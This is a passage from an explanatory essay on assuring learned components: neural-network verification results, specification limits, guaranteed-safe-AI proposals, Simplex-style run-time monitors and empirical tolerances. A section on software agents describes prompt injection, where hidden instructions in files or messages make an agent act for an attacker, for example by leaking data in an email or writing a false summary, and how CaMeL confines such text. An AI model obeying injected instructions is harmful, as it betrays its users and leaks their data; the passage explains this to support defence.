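The best-known early success involved ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original advice table took up more than two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce it in less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. It takes five numbers describing the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

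Engineers could write requirements for these networks because each input has a physical meaning. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) gives one in words: if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". The requirement doesn't specify which turn to advise. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio et al., 2025) describes this as typical of neural controllers, whose designers want to forbid unsafe actions without prescribing the right action in every situation.

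Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten such properties in *Reluplex*, using a constraint solver of the same name. The solver chose a ReLU unit's state only when the calculation required it, so it avoided checking most of the combinations. The researchers proved many of the properties and found counterexamples to others, but some checks took days and some did not finish.

The best tools now handle these cases easily. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three verifiers each settled all 186 combinations of network and property with a limit of 116 seconds per case. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. Not every failure indicates danger, since one property only requires that "clear of conflict" not be the worst-scored advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower.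 But the failures show that a network can learn a table well enough to look useful and still break rules that its designers wrote down.

Each property concerns one piece of advice at one moment, so even a full set of proofs would not show that two aircraft never collide. Whether they stay apart also depends on how they respond over the following seconds and on how accurately distances and speeds are measured.

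### How far the tools have come

The annual VNN-COMP gives every verifier the same networks, requirements and time limits, on rented computers of equal cost. In July 2026 the main track contained 3,373 cases. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Results for some of the benchmarks show how much the difficulty varies:

| Task | Constants per network | Time limit per case | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
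|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 pictures | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

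The winner solved every case in the sentence-classification benchmark, which uses tiny networks and supplies almost a third of all cases. Without that benchmark, the winner's share falls to 91%. The overall share also depends on which cases people submit. The transformer benchmark, for example, excludes cases that a simple method could already prove.

The number of constants in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner settled every case for VGG-16, a picture classifier with 138 million constants, but left more than a third undecided for transformers about two thousand times smaller. For ReLU networks, difficulty depends mostly on how many units could be either on or off for the permitted inputs. Some of the VGG-16 cases allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most units in a known state. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, also contain operations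 that are harder to bound than ReLU.

The traffic-sign result shows a weakness in the networks, not the verifier. These compact networks restrict most of their constants to +1 or −1, and they were required to recognise the same sign after small changes to a picture. No tool proved that any of the 45 cases met this requirement, but the winning tool found counterexamples in 36.

Developers can make a network's properties easier to prove by training it to meet the requirement. In the general method that Flinkow and colleagues describe, a search during training looks for the input in a permitted region that most violates the requirement. A formula turns the size of the violation into a penalty, and training adjusts the network to reduce both this penalty and the network's ordinary errors. A verifier still has to check the finished network, because the search may miss the worst input and make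 the penalty too low.

Training a network to make its robustness easier to prove can reduce its accuracy. A benchmark in the 2026 competition includes networks trained this way. One of them correctly labels 83.5% of the test pictures in CIFAR-10, a data set of small pictures on which ordinary networks have long exceeded 95%. For 66.0% of the test pictures, the verifier could prove that the network gives the correct label under any change of up to 2 steps out of 255 in each pixel value. When the permitted change was 8 steps, a similar network correctly labeled 57.2% of the unchanged pictures, and the verifier could prove robustness for 35.5% of all the test pictures. Across the benchmark's six networks, about 5% of 60,000 checks were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds each.

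### Errors in the proof tools

Verifiers are programs, so they can contain bugs. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for an incorrect one, but wrong answers remain common. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one.

Organisers can detect a false proof only if somebody knows or finds a counterexample. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, while the competition's winner reported 123. The benchmark's designers had filtered out nearly all cases with counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly answered "proved" would probably have received full marks. ACT also gave incorrect answers on ACAS Xu. Its perfect score is therefore weak evidence that it can verify transformers.

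Other benchmarks test the tools themselves. One turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks, and another hides counterexamples where the usual searches are unlikely to find them. But testing can't establish that a verifier is sound in general. A better remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a longer-term goal, is to require each tool to output its proof so that a separate program could check it. This may become more necessary as AI systems write more of the tools. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was created in two months using Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, and settled 3,108 cases with no recorded error.

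Rounding can also mean that a proof does not apply to the program that runs, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out. Many verifiers treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of almost every calculation. The competition's organisers evaluate every counterexample with one fixed version of the software, which makes borderline results repeatable but does not show what another computer would do with the same input. Some tools allow for rounding in their bounds, and developers can require a safety margin larger than any plausible rounding error.

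### The specification gap

A detector can be robust and still be wrong, for example if it answers "no pedestrian" to every picture. A proof of robustness that lets every pixel in a picture change by up to 1 on a scale of 0 to 255 covers an enormous number of pictures, but it does not show that the detector will find the next pedestrian the car meets.

*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) surveys the requirements that people can state precisely for neural networks. Some, such as robustness and monotonicity, compare a network's outputs on related inputs. Monotonicity requires that raising a certain input never lower the output. Other requirements link physical inputs directly to permitted outputs, as in ACAS Xu. For a network that interprets images, Seshia and colleagues favour starting from the behaviour of the whole system. Engineers can formalise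 the requirement that a car keep a minimum distance from pedestrians, because it concerns positions and speeds. They must then work out what the detector has to guarantee for the car to meet it.

The set of relevant pictures is as hard to define as the right answer. Cordeiro and colleagues note that a specification should cover only inputs the network could meet in operation, but that these inputs usually have no precise mathematical definition. Most specifications instead cover a small region around each picture in a data set. A new frame from a moving car will nearly always lie outside all those regions, because it will differ from each picture by more than the permitted amount in at least one pixel.

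The figure of 66.0% for proved robustness is a statistic about a sample of pictures. Each proof behind it is a logical result about the region around one picture, and it holds with certainty if the verifier is sound. But predicting how often the network will be right and provably robust on new pictures requires a representative sample, as ordinary testing does.

The permitted changes also often differ from those that matter on a road. *Science of Safe AI* contrasts bounded changes to pixels with rain, fog and alterations that people make to a scene. Researchers have begun to verify components against physically meaningful changes, but the ranges can be tiny. One benchmark in the 2026 competition covers movements of an indoor camera, and the winner proved 93 of the 100 cases. The movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a car at 70 km/h covers in about half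 a millionth of a second.

A more ambitious approach uses a second neural network to generate the pictures. In another of the benchmarks, this network draws a road scene from five numbers, one for the distance to a vehicle ahead and four for the surroundings. The network under test must use the picture to estimate that distance. A verifier can treat the two networks as one function with five inputs and check the estimate for every scene within a chosen range. The winner proved 8 of the 21 cases and refuted 12. Unlike pixel robustness, this requirement defines the correct answer. But the proof covers only the pictures that the drawing network can produce, and someone still has to show that these resemble what a real camera would record.

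Robustness proofs are still useful despite the specification gap. They could rule out, for a given scene, a false alarm or missed obstacle caused by one stray laser point, as in the Apollo tests. They are strongest where engineers can say in physical terms what must never happen, and weakest where the main question is whether the network recognises what is in front of it.

### Proving a failure rate

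Proof can also cover requirements that allow exceptions. If engineers can write down the probability distribution of the inputs, a verifier can prove that the failure rate stays below a tolerance.

The network from the hand proof can illustrate this. Suppose that x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, that an output below 0.1 counts as a failure, and that the tolerance is 10%. From 1 to 2 the output is always 1, so half of the probability is safe at once. The verifier then halves the undecided part repeatedly:

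- From 0.5 to 1 the output is at least 0.5. At most 25% of inputs can now fail.
- From 0.25 to 0.5 the output is at least 0.25, leaving at most 12.5%.
- From 0.125 to 0.25 the output is at least 0.125, leaving at most 6.25%.

The requirement holds because 6.25% is below the tolerance. The verifier did not need to calculate the exact failure rate, which is 5%. The result needs no confidence level because the proof does not rely on a random sample, which could have underrepresented failures by chance.

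Boetius and colleagues apply the same idea to larger networks, using fast bounding methods from ordinary verification. Their tool computes a lower and an upper bound on a probability and tightens both until they show whether the requirement is met. On a set of ACAS Xu problems about how likely the advice is to stay the same when the inputs change slightly, the tool took 21 seconds on average, while an earlier tool, SpaceScanner, took 33 minutes. These networks have five inputs, and the method would be far harder to apply to pictures, which have thousands.

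A proved failure rate, like a measured one, holds only for the assumed distribution of inputs. Engineers at a factory may know the distribution of a sensor's noise well enough to write a formula for it, but nobody has a comparable formula for the scenes that a car's camera will record.

One remedy is to prove the requirement for a whole set of distributions, so that engineers need not know which one is right. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for this and tests it on networks that should express low confidence when shown an unfamiliar kind of picture. For noise from any distribution in a given set, the method raised the guaranteed probability that a network is more confident about a familiar picture than an unfamiliar one from 5% to 23%. Random guessing scores 50%, so even the improved guarantee was too weak to be useful, although the networks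 may have performed much better than the guarantee.

Other methods give up certainty to handle larger networks. Randomised smoothing, for instance, runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and derives a robustness guarantee that holds with a stated confidence.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof from single networks to the effects of advanced AI systems on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues published in 2024, proposes three parts:

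- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may establish a bound on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

Clark Barrett, who worked on the ACAS Xu proofs, and Sanjit Seshia, who led the specification survey, are among the paper's authors. Their proposal in effect addresses the specification gap by stating requirements about the world instead of the network's raw inputs and outputs. For the braking car, the world model would cover the road, the pedestrian's possible movements, the brakes and the camera. The specification could limit the probability of a collision per hour of driving.

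The 2026 verification competition included a small example with all three parts. A neural network predicts operating settings for an electricity grid. Attached equations calculate whether the settings would overload a line, push a voltage outside its limits or break another physical constraint. The verifier checks that any violation stays within a tolerance across a range of electricity demands. The winning verifier proved this in 62 of the 69 cases and found counterexamples in 6.

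#### The world model as an empirical claim

A proof about a world model applies to the world only if the model is accurate, and no proof can establish that. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that the physical world is too complex to capture in such systems for many of the threats that matter. One benchmark in the competition illustrates the problem on a small scale. To check whether a controller keeps a drone stable, it replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them. The winner proved 68 of the 80 cases, but those proofs are about the imitation, and the real drone may behave differently.

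Dalrymple and colleagues accept that every guarantee is relative to the world model, but they argue that the model need not be exact as long as its treatment of uncertainty is conservative. A model of the braking car could allow any grip between that of a wet road and that of a dry one, and the proof would have to hold for every value in that range. They also propose watching for observations that contradict the model, so that the system can switch to a safer mode.

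These replies are persuasive for some systems. Power engineers have tested their equations for more than a century, so a proof that relies on them moves the uncertainty from an opaque network to something people understand much better. The benefit largely disappears if the world model is another opaque network trained on similar data. A cautious world model can also make a system less useful. If the model allows a pedestrian to jump in any direction at any moment, a car may be provably safe only if it crawls past every pavement. Switching to a safer mode helps only if such a mode exists and the contradiction appears in time.

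#### Harms that resist a formula

The other main objection is that many harms are hard to define mathematically. A collision can easily be defined as two bodies occupying the same place, but there is no similar definition of medical advice that misleads a patient. If a definition fails to exclude some harmful actions, an AI system that searches for permitted actions may find exactly those.

The proposal does not require developers to formalise everything people value. They can instead limit a system to a particular task and require conditions stricter than safety needs. A grid controller, for example, can keep every voltage well inside its limits without a general theory of human welfare. This approach works when the specification covers the system's effects. It helps much less with a general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of people about any subject, because the harm may come through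 users' beliefs and later actions. Restricting the assistant to tasks with formal specifications would remove most of its uses.

#### The state of the work in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds speculative research, committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, with Dalrymple as the programme's first director. The plan was to use advanced AI to help build the world models and proofs, which people could then inspect. This division of labour makes sense for proofs, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. It helps less with world models, because a checker can confirm that a model is consistent but needs evidence to tell whether it is true.

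Neural-network verification has not yet reached the standard the proposal needs. VNN-COMP still does not require an independently checkable proof when a tool answers that no counterexample exists, and its largest image classifier is thousands of times smaller than today's leading general-purpose models. Progress on specifications has been more encouraging. Cordeiro and colleagues had criticised the competition's specification language because a requirement could refer to only one network at a time. Ladner and colleagues report that a new version, released in 2026, removes this limit and also handles non-linear formulas.

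Some researchers who also want explicit models and proofs have chosen a more limited target. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, consider machines such as cars and drones that use large general-purpose models. They see severe problems of scale and specification in verifying those models directly. They propose using the models to help build a symbolic description of the scene, listing objects, positions and relations, and applying proofs to the parts of the system that work from that description. They warn that sensor noise and recognition errors carry over into the description, so their design keeps a run-time monitor and a separately verified controller that can take over from the learned one.

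## The case for enclosing learned components in conventional software

Zheng and colleagues' proposed design follows the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s for control software that engineers could not fully verify. In a Simplex system, the learned component proposes an action, and a simpler program with a logical specification determines whether the action takes effect. Engineers must verify the simpler program but need not prove anything about the learned component.

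Even Parnas and Boiten allow for learned components whose errors the rest of the system can contain. The survey *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points out that the argument for such a system's safety must then rest mostly on the enclosing software.

### How Simplex works

A Simplex system has four parts:

- The advanced controller does the work in normal conditions. It may be a neural network.
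- The fallback controller is simple enough to verify. It may do nothing more than brake, hover or turn away.
- The run-time monitor reads the state of the system, such as its position and speed, at regular intervals.
- The switching rule uses those readings to select the controller whose commands reach the motors.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares a learned component enclosed in conventional software to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The instructor has to take over while there is still room to stop, so the hardest part to design is the rule for when to switch control.

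Suppose a delivery vehicle is heading for a wall at 10 metres per second. It can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at no more than 2 m/s², and the monitor checks it ten times a second. At worst, the advanced controller could accelerate at the limit until the next check, which would bring the vehicle 1.01 metres closer and raise its speed to 10.2 m/s. The fallback would then need 10.2² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10.4 metres to stop. The rule must therefore switch to the fallback if the wall is less than about 11.4 metres away. Otherwise, the advanced controller can safely keep control until the next check. This reasoning covers every command the network could give, so it requires no knowledge of how the network works.

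*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming framework built around such rules and tests it on a drone that patrols a city. In traditional Simplex systems, the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). SOTER instead returns control to the advanced controller when the drone reaches a second, smaller region well inside the safe one. In 104 hours of simulated flight, the fallbacks took over 109 times, and the advanced controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time.

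The drone still crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. SOTER's proof of safety assumes that the fallback starts on time, but in these cases the computer ran it too late. In the wall example, starting the fallback half a second after the last safe moment would cause a collision at about 7 m/s. The proof also relies on accurate estimates of the drone's position. The researchers simplified the task by using fixed obstacles in known places and no wind.

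Enclosure also restores some of the compositionality that Boiten finds lacking in neural networks. Desai and colleagues put separate enclosures around the route planner, the motion controller and the battery management. Each enclosed module has an exact specification even if the component inside has none. The motion controller must keep the drone within a certain distance of the planned route, so engineers can check the route without considering how the drone will follow it. They can also retrain an enclosed network without repeating the proof, provided the assumptions about what the drone can physically do still hold.

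The fallback does not always need to be proven safe in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that proof with checks during operation, so even the fallback can be a neural network. They prove that their design prevents collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the networks occasionally give unsafe commands.

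### Flight tests on an F-16

Some fighter aircraft already carry a system of this kind to protect their pilots. It predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls up. The human pilot plays the role of the advanced controller that nobody can verify.

A sudden takeover can disrupt a mission, so Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, blend the two controllers' commands. Their software repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began its fallback manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from its current state. The smallest safety margin along the predicted path is h, and while h is not negative the software applies this formula:

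> command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command, with λ = e^(−βh)

When the margin is zero, λ is 1 and the fallback has full control. The constant β sets how quickly the fallback's share shrinks as the margin grows. If that share is one half at a margin of 1, it is one quarter at a margin of 2 and about 3% at a margin of 5.

In September 2024, the researchers tested the software on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in 14 scenarios over five flights. A human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. In one test, the software enforced a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them while the pilot pushed against each in turn. The software never took full control from the pilot.

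Singletary and colleagues report that all 14 tests succeeded, although the measured g-force sometimes exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g. The software kept its commands within the limit, but the aircraft's response was more complicated than in the software's equations. The formal guarantee applies only to those equations, which treat the aircraft as a point mass and ignore wind. A slightly stricter limit in the software could have prevented the overshoot. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and the software intervened earlier than necessary near the floor.

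The mathematical proof places few conditions on the pilot's commands, so it could also cover commands from a neural network. But the tests do not show whether a network could continue its task after an override. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) examines this for drones. When a supervisor sometimes stepped in as traffic conflicts developed, a standard learned controller failed about 47% of the missions it would otherwise have completed. Controllers adapted to interruptions reduced this to between 24% and 38%.

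Intervention can also help a weak controller complete its task. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a learned drone controller completed one type of mission in 7 of 36 attempts on its own and in 19 of 36 with fixed safety rules around it. It still failed 17 times with the rules, so they did not make it dependable.

### What the monitor has to perceive

The switching rule for the delivery vehicle needs the distance to the wall. If that distance comes from the network that the monitor supervises, an error in the network can make the monitor fail too. A monitor therefore often needs its own perception system.

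*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration by the aerospace company Collins in which an aircraft taxis by camera. A neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line. Three conventional monitors make the same estimate, one using GPS, one using hand-written image processing to find the painted line, and one using motion sensors. Verified software selects the most reliable estimate and commands the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. The engineers deliberately used a network trained badly, on morning pictures only, and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitoring system intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

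Cofer asks whether engineers can build a monitor and fallback that are easier to verify than the network. On a taxiway they can, because GPS and a map show where the pavement is. The monitor can also be less precise than the network, since it only has to keep the aircraft on the pavement, whereas the network has to follow the line smoothly.

A pedestrian detector is harder to enclose. To catch a missed pedestrian, the monitor has to find that pedestrian itself, which is the task that required a neural network. A radar or lidar monitor can avoid part of the problem by detecting any solid object in the car's path without recognising it as a person. But it may brake for a harmless object or miss a child about to step into the road.

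In some systems, the protective function itself depends on a learned component. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) studies an automated parking system whose emergency brake acts when a neural detector reports an obstacle within a critical distance. Fog, rain and poor light can make that detector unreliable. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose measuring such conditions during use and calculating how far to trust the detector at that moment. The car could then slow down or stop when fog makes misses more likely, although the calculation would not reveal a missed pedestrian.

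The monitor also needs its own specification. For a neural autopilot in formation flight, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) uses hazard analysis to determine which constraints the monitor should enforce. If engineers leave out a constraint, even a perfectly implemented monitor will not prevent the corresponding accident. Zheng and colleagues add that some requirements are impossible to monitor because they concern future events or hidden physical states, or because the check would take too long.

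### How often both fail

The benefit of a monitor depends on how often it misses the errors that the component actually makes:

> rate of uncaught errors = rate of component errors × share of those errors that the monitor misses

Suppose the component errs once in 1,000 demands and the monitor misses 1% of those errors. Undetected errors then occur at a rate of 1/1,000 × 1/100, or once in 100,000 demands. This hundredfold reduction explains much of the appeal of enclosure.

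Suppose that fog causes the component's errors and also impairs the monitor, so that it misses half of them. The combined rate is 1/1,000 × 1/2, or 1 in 2,000. That is fifty times the first result, although the component's own error rate has not changed.

Fog can have a large effect even if it causes only some of the errors. If 40% of the component's errors occur in fog, and the monitor misses 50% of those but only 1% of the rest, it misses 20.6% overall. The combined rate is then about 1 in 4,900, and nearly all the uncaught errors occur in fog.

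Engineers therefore cannot multiply the component's average error rate by the monitor's average miss rate unless they have shown that the two fail independently. Writing the programs separately does not ensure this. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, students wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because cases that were hard for one programmer tended to be hard for others.

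Two neural networks may share even more weaknesses. Serban, in *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty*, argues that only neural networks perform well enough at tasks such as recognising objects, and that algorithms built in the same way have the same weaknesses. A monitor based on a different physical principle is more promising. In Serban's example, a drone is flying too high to meet birds, so a reading from an ordinary altimeter can justify rejecting a report of a bird.

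Running the monitor separately from the learned component prevents some shared failures. In NASA drone tests that Ancel (2024) describes, the safety software ran independently of the unassured autopilot, so a crash in one program would not necessarily have stopped the other. Separate programs can still fail together if they rely on the same camera, map or mistaken assumption. To measure how often this happens, testers have to run the monitor on errors the component has made and report the miss rate for each relevant condition, such as fog, darkness or rain. Those rates do not apply when an attacker searches for inputs that defeat both programs.

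### False alarms and missing fallbacks

A monitor can also reject correct outputs. Suppose the monitor from the first calculation wrongly rejects 1% of them. In 100,000 demands, the component makes 100 errors and the monitor catches 99, but it also stops 999 correct outputs. About ten in eleven interventions are unnecessary. These may only cause delays in a program that sorts mail, but in a car each one could be an emergency stop in traffic.

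Engineers can make the monitor more tolerant, but it will usually miss more real errors. Milder interventions, like the command to slow down in the taxiing demonstration, make each false alarm less disruptive without increasing the number of missed errors. They work only if the system still has time to respond when the danger turns out to be real.

Simplex also needs a state that the fallback can reach and where the system will stay safe. A parking car can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so the F-16's fallback keeps flying and works only if the aircraft has enough room to turn. Serban notes that a car's braking system can't shut down after a fault either, because the driver needs it to reach a safe place. One system Phan and colleagues studied is an artificial pancreas, which controls a patient's insulin. Too much or too little insulin is dangerous, so a fallback that just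 stops the pump would not be safe for long.

### Permission and data-flow rules for software agents

A software agent is a language model that can use tools such as a mailbox or a payment service. Doing nothing is more often a safe fallback for such an agent. If a rule blocks an email, for example, the user can usually send it later. The main danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, message or file that the agent will read. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's text in the same form, so it may follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

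Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, do not try to make the model recognise such attacks. Their system, CaMeL, limits what the attacker's text can cause. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes how the parts work together:

1. A privileged language model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It does not see the contents of untrusted messages or files.
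2. A conventional program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs information from untrusted text, a quarantined language model extracts it. This model cannot call tools or change the plan.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a fixed policy examines the tool, the values and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

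Suppose a user asks the agent to send a budget to the accountant whose address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who has edited the notes cannot add a step that deletes files, because the privileged model wrote the plan without reading the notes. The attacker could still replace the accountant's address, but the labels let the policy refuse to send the budget to anyone who does not already have permission to read it.

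The resulting guarantee is logical. Whatever the notes contain, they cannot change the planned steps or make the system execute a call that the policy forbids. This assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, the labels and policy are correct, and the interpreter has no relevant bugs. The guarantee does not depend on a failure rate, so an attacker gains nothing by trying thousands of wordings.

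Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a collection of tasks involving email, banking and similar services. An agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Some tasks are difficult under CaMeL because the right next step depends on text that the privileged model is not allowed to read. These results are for 2025 models, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) expects the gap to narrow as models become better at planning and writing code. That paper also extends CaMeL to groups of agents, where text that one agent has read can reach another. CaMeL treats such text as untrusted data for each agent that receives it.

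Ordinary access restrictions are less precise than CaMeL's. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that permits an agent to send email cannot stop an injected instruction from sending confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL can allow one email and deny another because it tracks where each value came from. But the paper criticises CaMeL's use of Python for the plans. For example, an error may stop a Python program at a point that depends on private data, so an outsider who sees which steps ran could learn something about the data. The paper recommends a special language that would let engineers check for such leaks before the program runs.

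Somebody also has to write the policies. If they are too loose, the agent can leak data while obeying every rule. If they are too strict, the agent will keep asking the user for permission, and people who receive many requests may approve them without reading.

CaMeL does not stop an attacker from changing the meaning of the text that the agent returns. If a user asks for a summary of an email, an attacker's instruction hidden in the email may make the quarantined model write a false summary. The agent breaks no rule about actions or data flow, because it takes the planned steps and sends the summary only to the user, but the user may act on false information.

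The same is true when there is no attacker. A rule can stop a medical assistant from issuing prescriptions, but it cannot determine whether the assistant's advice to a patient is true. *Science of Safe AI* identifies the lack of ground truth during use as a general limit on run-time monitoring. Conventional software can compare a recommended dose with a published maximum, but a dose below the maximum may still be wrong for the patient who asked.

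## The case for tolerances and empirical validation

Supporters of tolerances would state how often and how badly a learned component may fail, then measure whether it stays within those limits. Hospitals already accept fallible methods on a similar basis. A laboratory test misses some infections, and two specialists can read the same scan differently, but hospitals use both because somebody has measured how often they go wrong and judged the rate acceptable for the purpose.

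The main argument for this approach is that perception errors are unavoidable. The National Academies conclude that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect, partly because distant objects are ambiguous in fog or poor light and training favours common cases over rare ones. They note that an error rate of 5% counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, while some critical subsystems need failure rates below one in a billion. They consider it essentially impossible to close that gap through statistical learning alone. Developers who use such a component therefore have to decide how much error the rest of the system can tolerate.

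The National Academies also reject the idea that a system is either safe or unsafe. They define risk by the frequency and severity of harm, and call a system safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates.

### A full specification for the pedestrian detector

The limits that Borg and colleagues set for SMIRK's detector had no confidence level and mostly counted single pictures. A fuller specification, for a detector that supports a human driver, might look like this (the numbers are illustrative):

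| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Operating domain | Roads with a limit of 50 km/h or less, in daylight or under street lighting, with at least 100 metres of visibility |
| Unit of counting | An encounter, meaning an approach in which the car will hit a pedestrian unless the driver or the system brakes |
| Metric | A miss is an encounter in which the detector has not reported the pedestrian by 1.5 seconds before impact. A report requires a correctly placed box in at least three of five consecutive pictures |
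| Tolerance | Misses in at most 1% of encounters, and false reports that would trigger braking at most once per 10,000 km |
| Subgroups | The 1% limit applies separately to adults, children and wheelchair users, and to daylight, darkness and rain |
| Confidence level | 95% for each limit |
| Test data | Encounters that people outside the development team record or stage, in the proportions expected in use |
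| Action | If the detector fails any test, the maker does not release it. If records from use show that it exceeds a limit, the maker restores the last version that passed, informs drivers and investigates |

The deadline of 1.5 seconds makes the metric reflect harm, because a later report would probably not prevent a collision. A car at 50 km/h covers about 21 metres in that time. It needs about 14 metres to stop on a dry road, plus 7 metres if the system takes half a second to respond. Counting encounters also avoids treating five nearly identical pictures of one pedestrian as five independent tests.

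The detector must pass a separate test for each limit. If it breaks the limit for children, it will pass that test at most 5% of the time, so it cannot pass the whole set more often than that. This puts the maker at a disadvantage, because a good detector has more chances to fail a test through bad luck.

The maker must settle all of this before testing begins. Otherwise it could see the results and then drop a subgroup, redefine a miss or exclude rain from the operating domain.

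### What an average can hide

An obvious objection to a single failure rate is that a component can meet it by doing well in common conditions and badly in rare ones. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, give an example. They trained an object detector on BDD100K, a set of 100,000 labelled driving pictures, then counted how many of the people in a separate set of pictures it found:

| Conditions | Found | Missed | Share found |
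|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All pictures | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 22.7% |

The overall figure does not show the result in fog. With only 22 fog cases, the true share found in fog could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 45%, even if the cases were independent. The sample is large enough to show a serious weakness but too small to measure it precisely.

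CUBICS records this uncertainty for each situation. If the detector finds r people and misses s, the method assigns r/(r + s + 2) to success, s/(r + s + 2) to failure and the remaining 2/(r + s + 2) to uncertainty. The uncertainty is about 0.08 for fog at dawn or dusk and 0.0005 for clear days. The test pictures contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. A simple percentage would give a success rate of zero, but CUBICS assigns two thirds to uncertainty, so engineers can see that they need more pictures before drawing a conclusion.

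Testing every combination of conditions is still impractical. Ten conditions with three possible values each produce 59,049 combinations, most of which would have no data. Engineers therefore have to choose the subgroups where they expect poor performance or severe harm, and they may overlook one. Misses within a subgroup also differ in severity. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that they count missing a distant, half-hidden person the same as missing one in plain view near the car.

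The National Academies recommend dealing with rare conditions before testing begins. Developers would divide the operating domain into scenarios, set a required accuracy for each and collect training data until the component reaches it. They could also penalise errors more heavily during training where the harm would be worse. This changes the usual aim of machine learning, which is to minimise the average error even if the component performs poorly in rare cases. A separate team would specify and collect its own test data.

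### From a permitted hazard rate to a tolerance

A tolerance of 1% needs a justification. Developers can derive one by starting from the rate of accidents or dangerous failures that the whole system may have and working down to the component. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does this for an aircraft on the ground. A neural network looks for No Entry signs, and the system warns the pilots if they are approaching a forbidden area. The derivation has four steps:

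1. A missing warning counts as a minor failure because the pilots are also looking for signs. Aviation guidance permits such a failure at most once per 1,000 flight hours.
2. Engineers divide this allowance among the parts of the system that could cause the failure. An earlier safety assessment gave the sign detector 4 failures per 10,000 flights. An average flight passes two signs, so the effective limit is 2 per 10,000 taxi operations.
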